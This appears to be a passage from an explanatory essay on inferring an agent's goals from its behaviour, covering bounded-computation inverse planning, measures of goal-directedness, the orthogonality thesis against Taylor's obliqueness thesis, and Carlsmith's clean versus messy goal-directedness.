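The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's actions. The standard method assumes that the agent's mistakes are random and must work out a good policy for every possible goal in advance. In the last column, it also received the agent's whole path beforehand, which let it concentrate on the relevant situations.

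| Task | Possible goals | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Standard method | Standard method, path known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did badly on the larger tasks mostly because it ran out of computation. In the maze with the gems, it averaged 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the new method. The observer also has limited computation, and saves a great deal of it by assuming the agent plans only a little at a time. The last column suggests this saving explains much of the new method's advantage in accuracy.

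However, the new method's inferences were much closer to people's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths through the mazes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and asked at intervals which gem the agent wanted. The correlation with people's answers was 0.89 for the new method and 0.51 for the standard method with the path known beforehand. When the agent turned back for a second key, people revised their guesses about its goal, and the new method's estimates changed too. The standard method's estimates changed more slowly because it treated turning back as probably a random mistake.

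These methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by considering only certain kinds of planner, none of them contrarian. How well they infer the goal therefore depends on whether the real planner is close to one they consider. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this with paths produced by five people, and their method ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in the word task.

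Later research covers more kinds of goals and limits. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a goal as a short computer program, so the observer doesn't need a finite list of goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes methods, related to economists' work on limited attention, that estimate both what an agent values and how much effort it spends gathering information.

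Ignoring an agent's computational limits can make it impossible to infer the agent's goal correctly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 trips by a driver with limited attention, then looked for rewards that would explain the trips if the driver had noticed everything. None of the fitted rewards captured the driver's behaviour, even with allowances for random choices and impatience.

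*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers every model of the world that could explain an agent's past behaviour, and the actions each model might lead the agent to take in a new situation. If all these actions are safe, an observer may not need to know which model the agent has.

### Can anyone measure how goal-directed an agent is?

Before asking which goal an agent has, an observer might want to know how far it pursues any goal. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring this by how well we can predict the agent's behaviour if we assume it maximises a given utility function. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese scores high. A mouse that wanders at random scores low, but so could one that wants the cheese and keeps getting lost.

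Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate effort from ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They compare an agent's performance with the best it could achieve by fully using the abilities it has, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and full use of its abilities scores 1:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{achievable} - \text{random}}$$

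Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks that it must first measure. Random choices give a 20 cm tower on average, the agent could reach 60 cm given how accurately it measures, and it builds one of 50 cm. Its goal-directedness score is the fraction of the possible improvement over random choices that it achieves, which is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. An agent that measures more accurately and could have reached 80 cm scores only 0.5 for the same tower. An agent with poor abilities can therefore be fully goal-directed if it does as well as those abilities allow.

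The score depends on what the observer counts as an ability. If she treats the agent's careless habit of measuring each block only once as a fixed limit, the score goes up. Theorists of bounded rationality have the same trouble deciding which of a person's limits count.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse next to a black hole ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so random movement gets it there as well as any other movement. A measure can deal with this by giving a score of zero whenever the agent cannot affect the outcome. But whether the agent can affect the outcome depends on how we describe the outcome. If the description includes the time of arrival, the mouse can affect it.

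An observer also has to decide how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop feeling hungry. We could test these possibilities by moving the cheese or replacing it with bread, but we could always describe the goal in more detail. Inferring goals is harder when there are other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese and one turns away, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To judge that, it has to consider what its rival thinks about it, and so on. The computation required grows very quickly with the number of possible decisions.

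Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside the agent may not help either. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a different program might have succeeded, so this is weak evidence about goals in general. Jenner and colleagues were able to read a chess network's planned move from its internal calculations, although a planned move is not a goal.

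Rajcic and Søgaard's argument establishes that a measurement of goal-directedness depends on the observer's choice of model, but it doesn't make every model equally good. If one observer thinks the mouse wants cheese and another thinks it wants to reach the left-hand wall, they will make different predictions when the cheese moves to the right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, though they admit that these may not match the situations agents later meet.

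### Is the goal a separate part of the agent?

All these methods describe an agent as having a goal and, separately, some means of pursuing it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky added a strong form, in which it is no harder to build an intelligent agent with one goal than with another, unless the goal itself is harder to pursue. On this view, we could give an agent more computation and leave its goal unchanged.

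Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents would come to share one goal as they became more intelligent. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that agents do not divide neatly into values that stay fixed and beliefs that improve with thought.

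Taylor expects an agent's values to change as it becomes more capable, partly because full consistency takes too much computation for any limited agent in a complex world. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pay 1 unit for each swap it likes. After three swaps, it would have what it started with and be 3 units poorer. A more capable agent would notice this and change its preferences. Taylor also points out that logical induction, the market method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, has no obvious part that stays fixed while the rest improves.

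Another argument is that learning can make an agent unsure of the concepts in which it expressed its goal. Someone who wants to act freely, for example, might learn physics and no longer be sure what acting freely means. They would have to translate the goal into their new picture of the world, and Taylor doubts that a satisfactory translation always exists. A commenter on her post replied that past failures to find a general method of translation are only weak evidence that none exists. Taylor answered that new theories often don't preserve the structure of old ones, and that choosing the least distorted translation would itself express a preference.

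Taylor also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Her mathematical example raises the probability of a fact about the world and reduces the utilities to compensate. We can check this with the driver's choice between the motorway, which takes 30 minutes, or 80 in a jam, and the back road, which takes 45.

Following Taylor's method, we double the weight on a jam, which raises its probability from one in five to one in three, and halve the importance of each minute on days with a jam. The motorway now scores −(⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 40) = −33.3 and the back road scores −(⅔ × 45 + ⅓ × 22.5) = −37.5. These are the original scores, −40 and −45, divided by 1.2, so the driver still takes the motorway. If we had changed only the probability, the motorway would have averaged 46.7 minutes and she would have taken the back road.

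But in this example the recipe works only if the outcome includes whether there was a jam, a condition that Taylor does not state. She writes the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, but it also depends on whether there is a jam. If the outcome is just "arrived after 45 minutes", the back road leads to the same outcome every day, and that outcome can't be worth both −45 and −22.5. An observer who assumes that the driver dislikes a 45-minute trip equally on all days can reject the second description. That assumption is reasonable, but it is another one that the driver's choices alone can't confirm.

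Some commenters thought that Taylor's arguments left much of the orthogonality thesis intact. One asked why a limited agent's goals should be easy to compute, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor replied that some goals require intelligence even to understand. For example, animals that can't do mathematics won't value elegant proofs. Another commenter thought that an agent of any intelligence could, in principle, have any coherent goal expressed in an accurate picture of the world. Taylor and this commenter both guessed the angle between intelligence and values, where 90 degrees means that they are independent. Taylor guessed 3 degrees and the commenter guessed 60, but Taylor admitted that it was unclear what question they were answering.

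An agent with limited computation can still have a goal that is separate from the process it uses to pursue it. A chess program can keep the rule for who has won in one file and its search code in another, and the rule stays the same whether the program has a second or an hour for each move. Taylor's argument is stronger for agents that nobody designed with this separation, including people.

*Human decision processes are not well factored* gives an everyday example. Someone proposes a tool, and a colleague asks whether there is a better way to do the same job. The proposer likes the idea partly because it is hers, so she finds it hard to consider this factual question fairly. With time and effort, she can separate her liking for the idea from her beliefs about its usefulness, but only for that decision. One commenter suggested that nothing with limited computation can separate beliefs and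 values completely, because it would have to examine far too many possible pictures of the world. If this means that no limited agent can have a separate goal, the chess program is a counterexample. The claim is more plausible if it is about how people revise their beliefs.

### Would more computation reveal the goal?

If an agent has a definite goal but can't see far enough ahead to pursue it well, giving it more computation could reveal things about that goal that its earlier behaviour could not. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead and has to choose between a room with a coin in it and an empty room that leads to a room with a painting. The agent goes for the coin whether or not it would value the painting more, because it never considers the painting. However long we watch, we can't tell what it would do if it looked two steps ahead.

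*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a general version of this result. Even an observer who knows how far ahead an agent plans may be unable to work out what a standard long-term planner with the same goal would do. Giving the agent more foresight might reveal this.

But if the agent had never settled how much it valued the painting, extra thought would give it a preference instead of revealing one. Ngo describes something similar when people adopt a broader principle to settle hard cases. If the agent is a computer program, a researcher could run several copies, let each consider the options in a different order, and compare their choices. If all the copies chose the same option, the agent probably had the preference from the start, but if their choices differed, it may not have had a definite one.

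More computation may also change an agent's behaviour very little, because the agent can do better by continuing to follow its rules of thumb. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes between agents whose goal is separate from their reasoning and agents whose apparent goal comes from a mix of habits, impulses and heuristics. He places people in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a biscuit without deciding to when they pass the jar.

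In a messy agent, values can also affect ability. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit people who work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob will probably do the job worse, because the animals' distress upsets him and he handles them more gently. Someone who judged Bob by his work might think he was lazy or didn't care about the money.

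Carlsmith thinks such habits may persist even in very advanced AI systems, because every real agent has limited resources and meets a limited range of situations. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, but her rules might fail if she started trading cryptocurrency.

Giving this trader an extra hour for each decision might not change what she buys, so we would learn little about her goal. Moving her to the cryptocurrency market would be a better test. If she noticed her losses and changed her rules, we could reasonably conclude that she wanted to make money. If she kept making the same kinds of trade, she might want something else, or she might have learned the rules so thoroughly that she no longer checked whether they made money.
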